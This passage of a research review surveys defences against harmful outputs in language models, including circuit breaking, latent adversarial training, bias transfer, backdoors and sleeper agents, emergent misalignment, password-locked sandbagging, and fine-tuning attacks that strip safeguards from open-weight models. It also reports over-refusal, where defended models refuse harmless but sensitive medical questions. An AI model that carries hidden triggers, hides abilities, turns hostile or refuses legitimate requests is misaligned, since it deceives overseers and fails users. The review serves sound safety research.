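The training data consist of harmful answers and a retain set of ordinary conversations, along with harmless questions that sound dangerous. For models that already refuse, the researchers kept the harmful answers but dropped the requests that led to them. The training then covers a model whose refusal has already failed. If a(x) is the original model's activation for a text x, and b(x) is the activation of the model in training, the two terms are

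L_reroute = max(0, cos(a(x), b(x))) for harmful text

L_retain = ‖a(x) − b(x)‖ for retained text

A harmful text might start with the activation (4, 4). At that point b equals a, so the cosine is 1 and the penalty is at its highest. If training moves the activation to (4, −4), at a right angle to the original, the cosine and the penalty both fall to zero. Because of the maximum in the formula, moving further, towards (−4, −4), would not reduce the penalty. The later layers would have turned (4, 4) into a harmful answer, but they now receive an unrelated activation and tend to produce a refusal or incoherent text. The retain term penalizes changes to other activations. For example, moving a harmless text from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) adds a penalty of 0.5.

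The total loss is a weighted sum of the two terms. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts it until the terms count equally. The training uses LoRA, and the finished model needs no extra computation at run time. A closely related unlearning method, RMU, pushes activations towards a fixed random vector. Zou and colleagues tried its loss in their own setting, but it failed to converge.

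The table gives the 2024 results as the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with. The average covers direct requests and nine kinds of attack. MT-Bench rates the quality of ordinary answers out of 10.

| Model | Average | When the answer had already begun to comply | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, refusal training | 76.7 | 95.0 | 7.60 |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 31.7 | 46.9 | 6.00 |
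| Mistral 7B, circuit breaking | 9.8 | 4.9 | 7.53 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 38.1 | 84.9 | 8.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 3.8 | 3.3 | 8.00 |

The middle column best supports the argument behind the method. Refusal-trained Llama complied with only 12.4% of direct requests, but with 84.9% when its answer had already begun to comply. Refusal training had mostly protected the start of the answer, while circuit breaking also worked later in the answer.

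In a related test on a model that accepts images, circuit breaking cut compliance with harmful requests by 84% compared with the original model under attack with altered images. Prompting the model to avoid harmful responses did not reduce compliance at all, and it lowered the model's score on a visual chat benchmark by 3.3%.

The paper describes the side effects of circuit breaking as minimal. That is fair for the models' abilities but less so for mistaken refusals, which rose on ordinary user conversations from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Protection from training on one category of harm carried over best to similar categories, so the method copes better with new wording than with new subjects. The paper limits its claims to single-turn conversations.

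Circuit breaking has continued to do well against fixed sets of attacks. *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline and found that it blocked an average of 97.4% of attacks on Llama 3 8B and 90.6% on a Mistral 7B model, compared with 63.2% and 6.6% for the original models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A fixed change to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability from an ordinary locked model but none from a circuit-broken one, because the rerouting happens again every time the model runs. However, the same paper acknowledges that stronger attacks that adapt to each input do break circuit breakers, so a determined attacker can succeed more often than the fixed attacks in *TraceRouter* did.

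### The gain over refusals trained at the output

Comparing circuit breaking with a model's original refusal training favours circuit breaking, which gets extra training on harmful material. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the output methods similar material in *X-Boundary*. They trained three models on conversations in which a user works towards a harmful request over several turns. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to produce refusals, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) taught them to prefer refusals to harmful answers. The table averages results over the three models, with three attacks and four tests of mistaken refusal.

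| Training | Attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Coding score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.9 | 58.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 43.3 | 53.1 |
| DPO | 22.4 | 26.7 | 57.9 |
| Circuit breaking | 10.9 | 37.2 | 58.1 |
| X-Boundary | 12.4 | 15.5 | 59.2 |

Circuit breaking stopped the most attacks and preserved coding ability, but its advantage over supervised fine-tuning depended on the model. On Llama 3 8B, 9.0% of attacks succeeded with circuit breaking and 9.3% with supervised fine-tuning. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 12.8% and 25.8%. Circuit breaking also made the models refuse more than a third of the harmless test requests. These requests were chosen to sound dangerous, and one of the paper's examples is a question about how methamphetamine harms the body. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but a clinic's patients often ask such questions.

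Lu and colleagues trace mistaken refusals of harmless but sensitive questions to the activations for those questions, which lie close to the activations for harmful ones, so rerouting catches both. Their method, X-Boundary, adds a third term to the circuit-breaking loss. The term pushes the activations of refusals to a right angle with those of the harmless but sensitive questions. This more than halved the mistaken refusals while allowing only slightly more attacks to succeed. Working on the activations has an advantage here, because training at the output gives a developer no direct way to separate the two groups like this.

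Latent adversarial training combines the two approaches. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the model still learns to refuse at the output, but under interference. If f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns those into an answer, each training step has two parts:

1. An adversary looks for a small change δ that makes g(f(x) + δ) as close as possible to a harmful answer.
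2. The model then trains to give a refusal despite δ.

The adversary can reach internal states that no training prompt would produce, so the model is also trained to refuse from those states.

On Llama 3 8B, an average of 19.6% of harmful requests succeeded across direct requests and five kinds of attack. Refusal training alone cut this to 6.0%. Adding adversarial changes to both the input embeddings and the hidden layers during training cut it to 1.8% but took nine times as much computation. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and compliance with harmless requests stayed above 99%. So most of the improvement came from refusal training, which targets the model's outputs, and acting on its internal states prevented most of the remaining harmful responses. The researchers still found prompts that got past the final model.

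Advocates of internal methods often justify them by saying that refusal training changes a model's answers but leaves its representations largely intact. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a hypothesis that depends on the model and the intervention. Internal methods can be justified even if it isn't true in general. Retraining the activations has made known attacks fail more often than refusal training alone, usually with little loss of ability, and it also works after an answer has started to go wrong. It hasn't made models secure against attackers who adapt, and without a loss term like X-Boundary's, it can make a clinic's chatbot refuse many of the people it is meant to help.

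## Do flaws and fixes in a shared model carry over to the systems built on it?

The main argument for fixing a shared model is that one repair reaches every product built on it. This is true only if the repair survives when downstream developers fine-tune the model, train a new head or just write a prompt.

Researchers have studied this carry-over most closely for social bias. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. If the hypothesis is right and a clinic's encoder associates surgeons with men, products built on it will tend to do the same, and the encoder's maker could fix them all by correcting the encoder.

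### A repair that partly survives fine-tuning

Hate speech detectors often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because they contain the name of a group. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tried to fix this once in a shared model, so that detectors built on it would inherit the fix. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on one set of posts, with a penalty whenever removing a group's name would have changed the prediction. They then replaced the model's classification head and fine-tuned the whole model on other posts, this time without the penalty.

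The table shows how unevenly the final detectors raised false alarms across groups, so lower numbers are better. The posts came from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final fine-tuning only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both stages, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both stages, penalty in the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
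| Final fine-tuning only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The repair clearly survived when both stages used posts from the same source. When the sources differed, most of the improvement came from the extra training, not the penalty. With Stormfront posts in the first stage and Gab posts in the second, the score fell by 7.8 points with the penalty and 6.0 without it. Applying the penalty in the final stage worked best in every column of the results. Jin and colleagues accept that their method doesn't match this, but recommend it because downstream developers don't have to collect sensitive data or design their own repair.

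A repair can also carry over and still leave the final model more biased than if it had skipped the first stage of training. The researchers reduced gender bias in a model that predicts occupations, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap between its scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 for a model trained in the same two stages without the repair and 8.0 for a model that skipped the first stage. The first stage therefore added more bias than the repair removed. Repairing two kinds of bias in one encoder was unreliable, and with Stormfront as a source it worked less well than repairing one.

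### Two sources of the same bias

Steed and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about upstream repairs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they removed bias-related directions from the model's embeddings, added random noise to them, or skipped pretraining.

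Neither the debiasing nor the random changes affected the final classifiers much. However strongly the researchers applied the debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". After the random changes, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the pattern in the ordinary model. For toxicity the correlation was 0.64, so pretraining seems to have mattered more there.

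In a regression analysis, the classifier's gender gap was more strongly associated with the fine-tuning data than with upstream bias. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the classifier's success rate on women relative to men. A reduction in upstream bias as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

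Changing the fine-tuning data didn't help much either. Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, and the bias barely moved. They also removed every comment that mentioned particular identity groups from the toxicity data. The pretrained model still classified the word "gay" as toxic, probably because of how people had used it in the pretraining text. The original pattern of bias disappeared only when the researchers both removed the mentions and skipped pretraining.

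The bias most likely had two sources, either of which was enough to produce it. A model can learn a stereotype from stereotyped biographies even if it has never seen one before, or it can retain one from pretraining that is absent from the new data. Removing only one source will therefore change the bias little, which may lead researchers to attribute all of it to the other.

The two studies also used different kinds of repair. Steed and colleagues subtracted directions from the embeddings, which does nothing to stop the model from relearning the association during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues trained the whole model on a similar task until group names had little influence on its predictions. They found that the gradient of this influence was also small, so the next round of fine-tuning restored it only slowly. Steed and colleagues regard their results as broadly consistent with that approach,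 since it also relies on fine-tuning to overwrite earlier bias.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the two tasks with BERT and also found that upstream changes had little effect. They then removed from the biographies the 75 words whose embeddings were closest to "he" or "she". This reduced the bias for every occupation, even with a pretrained model. Balancing pronouns had failed because words like "mother" still revealed a person's gender. However, their title overstates the result, because in the toxicity task, removing identity terms again worked only if the model had no pretraining.

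### Larger models, prompts and instructions

Developers now often adapt a large language model by writing a prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged, so no new training can overwrite a flaw. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured how often four models chose each of 40 occupations when a sentence contained "he" or "she", both in next-word predictions and in answers to prompted multiple-choice questions. For gender, the correlation between the two across occupations was at least 0.94. On a different test, the correlation was 0.98 for age but could be as low as 0.42 for nationality.

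A high correlation is unsurprising when the weights are the same and both measurements use nearly the same question. It also describes the pattern of the bias, not its size. On Llama 3 70B, the prompted version had less than half the average bias (9.9% compared with 22.0%). On Llama 3 8B, 100 examples chosen to contradict stereotypes, with extra examples for the most biased occupations, reduced the average from 27.8% to 15.1%. The correlation was still 0.91 because the same occupations remained the most biased. A downstream developer can therefore reduce an inherited bias considerably through the prompt, although Sivakumar and colleagues found no prompt that did so reliably across models and groups.

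Chatbots also go through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether instruction tuning or pretraining causes cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction data and on each other's, three times per combination. They then scored every model on 32 biases and checked which models had similar scores.

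Models with the same pretraining were more alike than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means more distinct groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. This order supports the paper's conclusion, and publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. But 0.104 indicates only loose groups, so the paper's claim that models "overwhelmingly retain" their pretraining biases is too strong. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which could account for part of the difference.

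In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through each stage of its training. They asked it 4,442 questions with many acceptable answers, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. They then put each question in 30 everyday scenarios, such as asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. After instruction tuning, the model answered "Monarch" every time to the direct question and in 93% of the scenarios, which they call a deep bias. When asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73% of direct attempts but only 13% of scenarios, which they call a shallow bias.

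Deep biases, meaning preferences that survive rewording, affected 9.8% of the questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of all training. Shallow biases, which depend on the exact wording, rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Most deep biases therefore came from pretraining, and the later stages mainly added shallow ones.

Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, but their figures support this only for prompts. An optimised prompt removed about 15% of the deep biases and 23% of the shallow ones. Further fine-tuning on varied answers removed about 42% of the deep biases and 41% of the shallow ones. The paper compares the drops in percentage points, which makes the drop in shallow biases look larger because there were more of them to begin with. The questions were deliberately harmless, so social biases might respond differently.

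### A recent test of an upstream repair

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, reduced stereotyping in three current language models before adapting them. They trained each model on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" until it gave "women" and "men" similar probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the stereotypical answer fell from 78% to 53%. Ordinary unlearning, which only lowered the probability of that answer and raised that of the other, made Gemma choose the opposite answer every time. Arzaghi and colleagues avoided this by also penalising any difference between the two probabilities.

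They then fine-tuned the repaired and original models to predict people's employment, income and credit risk. Fairness between men and women improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, with no significant change in accuracy. The table shows the size of the effect on the two larger datasets. The last two columns give the equalised odds gap, which measures how much error rates differ between men and women.

| Model | Gap between the two answers | Equalised odds gap, employment | Equalised odds gap, income |
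|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.275 → 0.265 | 0.300 → 0.280 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.258 → 0.244 | 0.315 → 0.280 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.318 → 0.288 | 0.399 → 0.362 |

The repair removed 85% to 93% of the gap in the shared model but only 4% to 11% of the gap in the finished classifiers, so most of their unfairness remained. On the smaller credit dataset, the gap for Llama rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

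Repairing both the model and the data sometimes worked much better than repairing either alone. In a separate test, Arzaghi and colleagues froze Llama and trained only a new head to predict employment. Repairing the model alone reduced the equalised odds gap from 0.268 to 0.258. Adding a copy of each training record with the gender switched, without repairing the model, reduced it to 0.262. Doing both reduced it to 0.167, and the other two models also improved far more with both. Such a pattern would arise if either the model or the data could sustain the bias alone. The effect did not recur on the income data or in the fine-tuned models, so the evidence is only suggestive.

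### When a new head is enough

Sometimes the backbone has already learned the features a product needs, but the head relies on the wrong ones. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies misleading cues, which predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. It cites a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but relied on metal markers specific to each hospital.

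Their main example is a set of pictures in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Suppose the backbone computes two numbers. The first is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the head adds the first number to twice the second, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, and the classifier labels it a landbird. A new head that gives the second number no weight classifies the bird correctly, with no change to the backbone. The real network's scores were likewise close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background.

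The network had learned features for recognising birds, even though it was right only 73.8% of the time on the type of picture it handled worst. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on ordinary pictures.

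Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the last layer, using a small set of pictures in which the background didn't predict the bird. This matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests and took far less computation. The repair is attractive for a downstream developer who can't change the encoder.

But it works only if the developer knows about the cue, and so can collect balanced examples, and the backbone has learned the useful feature. The second condition failed in an extreme test that paired a simple handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always predicted the label in training, the network didn't learn to represent the vehicles well enough for a new head to tell cars from trucks.

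Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) later applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy for the group the model serves worst, but the model remains susceptible to misleading cues. A new head can give a cue less weight, but it doesn't remove the cue from the features.

Jin and colleagues found a similar limit when they froze their repaired encoders and trained only the head. The unevenness of false alarms on Gab fell from 12.2 to 7.8. On Stormfront it rose from 6.9 to 8.2, and accuracy on harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned a group fell from 81% to 65%. They suggest that the head relies on simple cues because a frozen encoder leaves it too little flexibility.

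### Flaws that downstream training never touches

A new head can't help when the backbone represents an input wrongly. In *BadEncoder* (2021), Jia, Liu and Gong planted a backdoor in pretrained image encoders, and classifiers later trained on those encoders inherited it. The classifiers had normal accuracy on ordinary images but gave the attacker's chosen answer when an image contained a hidden trigger. One encoder could pass the backdoor to classifiers for several tasks, and the defences the researchers tested did not reliably stop it.

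The downstream developers' data were clean, so balancing or scrubbing them would have made no difference. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because they don't contain the trigger. Fine-tuning the whole model may not remove such a flaw. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study from Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, and the behaviour persisted through standard safety training. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that representations decay slowly when training on new data doesn't push a model to change them.

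The same reasoning applies to other flaws. A product is likely to inherit a hidden trigger from the shared model, or an association that its fine-tuning data don't address. If its developer only prompts the model, the product is likely to inherit almost any bias. Stereotypes in the product's own training data, or cues such as the metal markers in X-rays, can create a flaw even if the shared model doesn't have it. When the shared model and the product's data contain the same bias, as with occupations and gender, fixing only one may achieve little.

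### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Downstream training causes emergent misalignment, but its breadth depends on what the shared model already represents. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. When the training examples instead included a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class, the broader change did not appear. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the model must have learned something about the intention behind it.

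*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, looked for the cause inside the model by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. It found several features associated with misaligned characters. The most important was a "toxic persona" feature, whose activity predicted whether a model would become broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, so a developer can sometimes reverse the problem with even less data than the small dataset that caused it.

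The shared representation may also help developers prevent such changes. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, identified directions in a model's activations for traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. Shifts along these directions during fine-tuning closely tracked changes in the model's behaviour. The researchers could also use the directions before fine-tuning to flag training examples likely to cause an unwanted change. A provider that sells fine-tuning could screen its customers' data this way, but each customer would still have to check the finished product for the biases and misleading cues particular to its task.

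## Do safeguards survive when anyone can fine-tune the weights?

A company that sells fine-tuning through an API can screen its customers' training data, but a developer loses this control when it publishes a model's weights, because people can then fine-tune the model on their own computers. The only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights, and these have to withstand further training.

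### Copies of copies

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and trained, quantized or merged them. Quantizing stores a model's weights less precisely so that it runs on a smaller machine, and merging combines the weights of several models into one.

Developers share most such models on Hugging Face, a public website. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models there in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. By 23 November 2026 the site listed 3,265,679 models, of which 441,895 generate text, according to a count cited in *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026). Hugging Face reported in August 2026 that 151,448 models were built on Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day (quoted by Constellation Research). Alibaba puts the total at over 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). Such counts are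 uncertain partly because many developers don't record which model they built on. About a third of the models Laufer and colleagues examined had no documentation page, and Ritch compared the weights of published models and found several that may name the wrong parent.

Derived models often have descendants. One IBM language model, Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model (five fine-tuned versions and 13 quantized ones), and the rest descended from two of the fine-tuned versions. A safeguard in IBM's model would reach the last generation only if it survived every round of training in between. Licence terms don't reliably survive either. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive down the family tree, sometimes departing from the original model's terms.

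Filters on the provider's servers don't apply to downloaded copies of a model, and the developer can't recall those copies. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### How many training steps until the ability returns

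Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A defence can only make this more laborious, so researchers often measure tamper resistance as recovery time, the number of training steps until a removed ability returns. In symbols,

τ = min{t : L(θₜ) ≤ ε}

where θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, L is the model's average error on the attacker's task, and ε is the error at which the ability counts as restored. Each step updates the weights once, usually using a small batch of examples.

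Recovery time depends on the attack as well as the model. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP's biology questions, at each of five learning rates, until each version answered more than 60% correctly. The table compares the attacker's worst and best learning rates.

| Defence | Accuracy before retraining (%) | Steps at the worst learning rate | Steps at the best learning rate |
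|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9 | Not reached in 510 | 23 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1 | 300 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not reached in 510 | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2 | Not reached in 510 | 40 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not reached in 510 | 66 |

RMU, circuit breaking and RepNoise all act on the model's activations, and at the best learning rate they delayed the attacker by only 13 to 20 steps. TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, did better but failed within 66 steps. The 60% threshold is higher than the undefended model's starting accuracy, so these short runs more than reversed the unlearning.

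A developer who had tested RMU at only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that it resists retraining. Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred training steps. One step can use several examples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the table suggests that weak attacks explain much of the difference. An attacker might need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasted thousands of steps. Casper and colleagues don't know whether obtaining suitable training data would be a greater obstacle.

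### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

Recovery time measures how quickly a safeguard fails, whereas *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly safeguards fail when the attacker can search for a good method. The study tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Most of the attacks fine-tuned the weights, and one altered the model's activations while it ran.

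They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. They also rejected any attack that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Without that rule, the most "harmful" version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the test, down from 59%, and might have been of little use to a criminal.

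Every model's harmfulness score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models were no safer in a more limited test, where one attack raised Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and the 8B version to 0.83. Changes to the weights were the main danger for the 7B and 8B models, since altering the activations had a comparatively mild effect.

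Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. One used circuit breaking, which resists many prompt attacks but didn't withstand fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training, also failed, though they too can work against attackers who can only write prompts.

CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, helped only when the fine-tuning data was harmless. After malicious attacks, its average score was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's (lower is better). After fine-tuning on harmless data, which can also weaken refusals, it scored 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. That could help a clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot on appointment notes and doesn't want to weaken its safeguards by accident.

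TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 but reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left the Llama models with only 7% to 9% accuracy on MMLU-Pro, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was at least 0.70. Tuning a defence helped against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. In the best case, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such limits might be realistic for a fine-tuning service whose provider controls the training, but nobody can impose them on a downloaded model.

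The benchmark concentrates on defences that make models refuse. It says little about models that never learned the dangerous material.

### Testing the worst case before release

If refusals are likely to fail, a developer needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a risk assessment for an open model should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

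In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests, in which they played an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving the model's general abilities, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks.

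On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model exceeded the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the released model would therefore have missed this knowledge. On other biology tests, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, the modified model scored below experts.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity, where extra training barely helped because most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. OpenAI's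 safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either area, and the company released it.

OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk, because on most biology tests some existing open model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same malicious training, so the comparison probably understates what they could do. But the paper acknowledges that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any one of them adding much risk.

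METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including most of the six that METR considered urgent. OpenAI didn't publish the scores at which it would have classified the model as High risk, so outsiders can't check whether the model was close to them. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account.

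The test also left out the risk that someone builds on a model another group has already retrained. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model would exclude a biology start-up that substantially retrained the model for legitimate work and then published the new weights. Someone with few resources could then start from the start-up's model, whose abilities OpenAI never measured.

### No information, one step

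One explanation for these failures is that the defences hide a capability without removing it. The probing experiments support this, since probes often recovered answers that the unlearned models no longer gave. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even removing the information does not guarantee that a model will be slow to retrain.

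They assume perfect removal, meaning the mutual information between the representation z and the correct label y is zero. No predictor can then do better with z than without it.

In the paper's smallest example, the input x is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the correct label is x itself. The representation is z = ax, where a is a single weight, and the developer releases the model at a = 0. Every input then gives z = 0, so z contains no information about the label.

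An attacker now trains a to make z match the label. The error is ½(ax − x)², which equals ½(a − 1)² because x² is always 1. Its slope at a = 0 is −1. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times the step size, so one step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and z then equals the label for every input.

Retraining was easy because the input still contained the answer, and the model only had to learn to pass it on. Larger models also retain things that make retraining easier. The image classifier retrained without aeroplanes still had features that a probe could use to recognise them. A chatbot that has lost all its knowledge of poisons still has its general knowledge of chemistry and its ability to learn from text.

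A slightly larger example shows that two models with equally little information can respond to training in opposite ways. Let z = abx, so the error is ½(ab − 1)². Its slope is b(ab − 1) with respect to a and a(ab − 1) with respect to b. Rosati and colleagues compare releases at (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the middle row shows the results of the same formulas at (0, 0.1).

| Released at (a, b) | Information about the label | Slopes at release | After one step of size 1 | Steps until the error is below 0.01 |
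|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1 and 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0 | −0.1 and 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | 5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | (0, 0) | Never |

At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. But anyone with the weights can change b from 0 to 0.1 and then recover the task in five steps. The release at (0, 0) therefore resists only an attacker who uses gradient descent alone.

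Recovery time can also differ even when the information is fully preserved. Suppose a model with one weight, initially 0, trains on ten examples, moving halfway towards each example's label in turn. Nine examples are safe and labelled 0, and one is harmful and labelled +1 or −1. If the harmful example comes last, the weight ends at +0.5 or −0.5. If it comes first, the nine later steps shrink the weight to about +0.001 or −0.001. In both cases, the harmful label can be read from the weight's sign. But retraining on that label at the same rate until half the squared error is below 0.01 takes two steps if the harmful example came last and three if it came first.

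These examples rule out a guarantee that every model with zero information about a dangerous task needs more than one step to relearn it, because the model z = ax needs only one. A developer could reasonably exclude that model because nobody releases models with one weight, but the guarantee must then state how the real model learns differently.

An experiment on BERT-Tiny, a small language model, shows the same separation as the algebra. Rosati and colleagues removed a task from the model, reducing its accuracy from 91.7% to about 53%, close to guessing. The model then took 280 steps to relearn the task. Rearranging its weights cut this to 25 steps, even though its outputs, its internal representations and the information it contained stayed exactly the same. This comparison comes from a single run, but the difference is large. The researchers also used such rearrangements to retest models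 trained on filtered data.

A guarantee therefore has to cover both what the model can already do and how much it can learn during an attack. If a model can already do the dangerous task, its recovery time is zero however slowly it learns. If it can't, the developer has to limit how much progress any permitted attack can make. That limit has to hold throughout the attack, because the model's features change as it trains and a measurement taken at release may soon be out of date. Removing information may slow many attacks in practice, as Rosati and colleagues accept, but the amount removed isn't proof that it will.

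### Making the model hard to train

A developer could try to control the learning directly by publishing a model that works normally but is hard to train further. Rosati and colleagues' February 2026 paper on convergence rates does this with a method called SpecDef. SpecDef leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged but makes the error rise extremely steeply when certain combinations of weights change.

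Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both starting near 0, and an attacker wants to move v to 1 by minimizing the error ½ · 10,000u² + ½(v − 1)². With a step size of 1, any deviation of u from 0 grows almost 10,000 times larger at each step, which soon wrecks the model. The attacker therefore needs a step size of about 0.0001. But then v covers only 0.01% of its remaining distance per step and takes about 6,900 steps to get halfway. In a real model, updates this small can be lost in rounding, in which case training achieves nothing.

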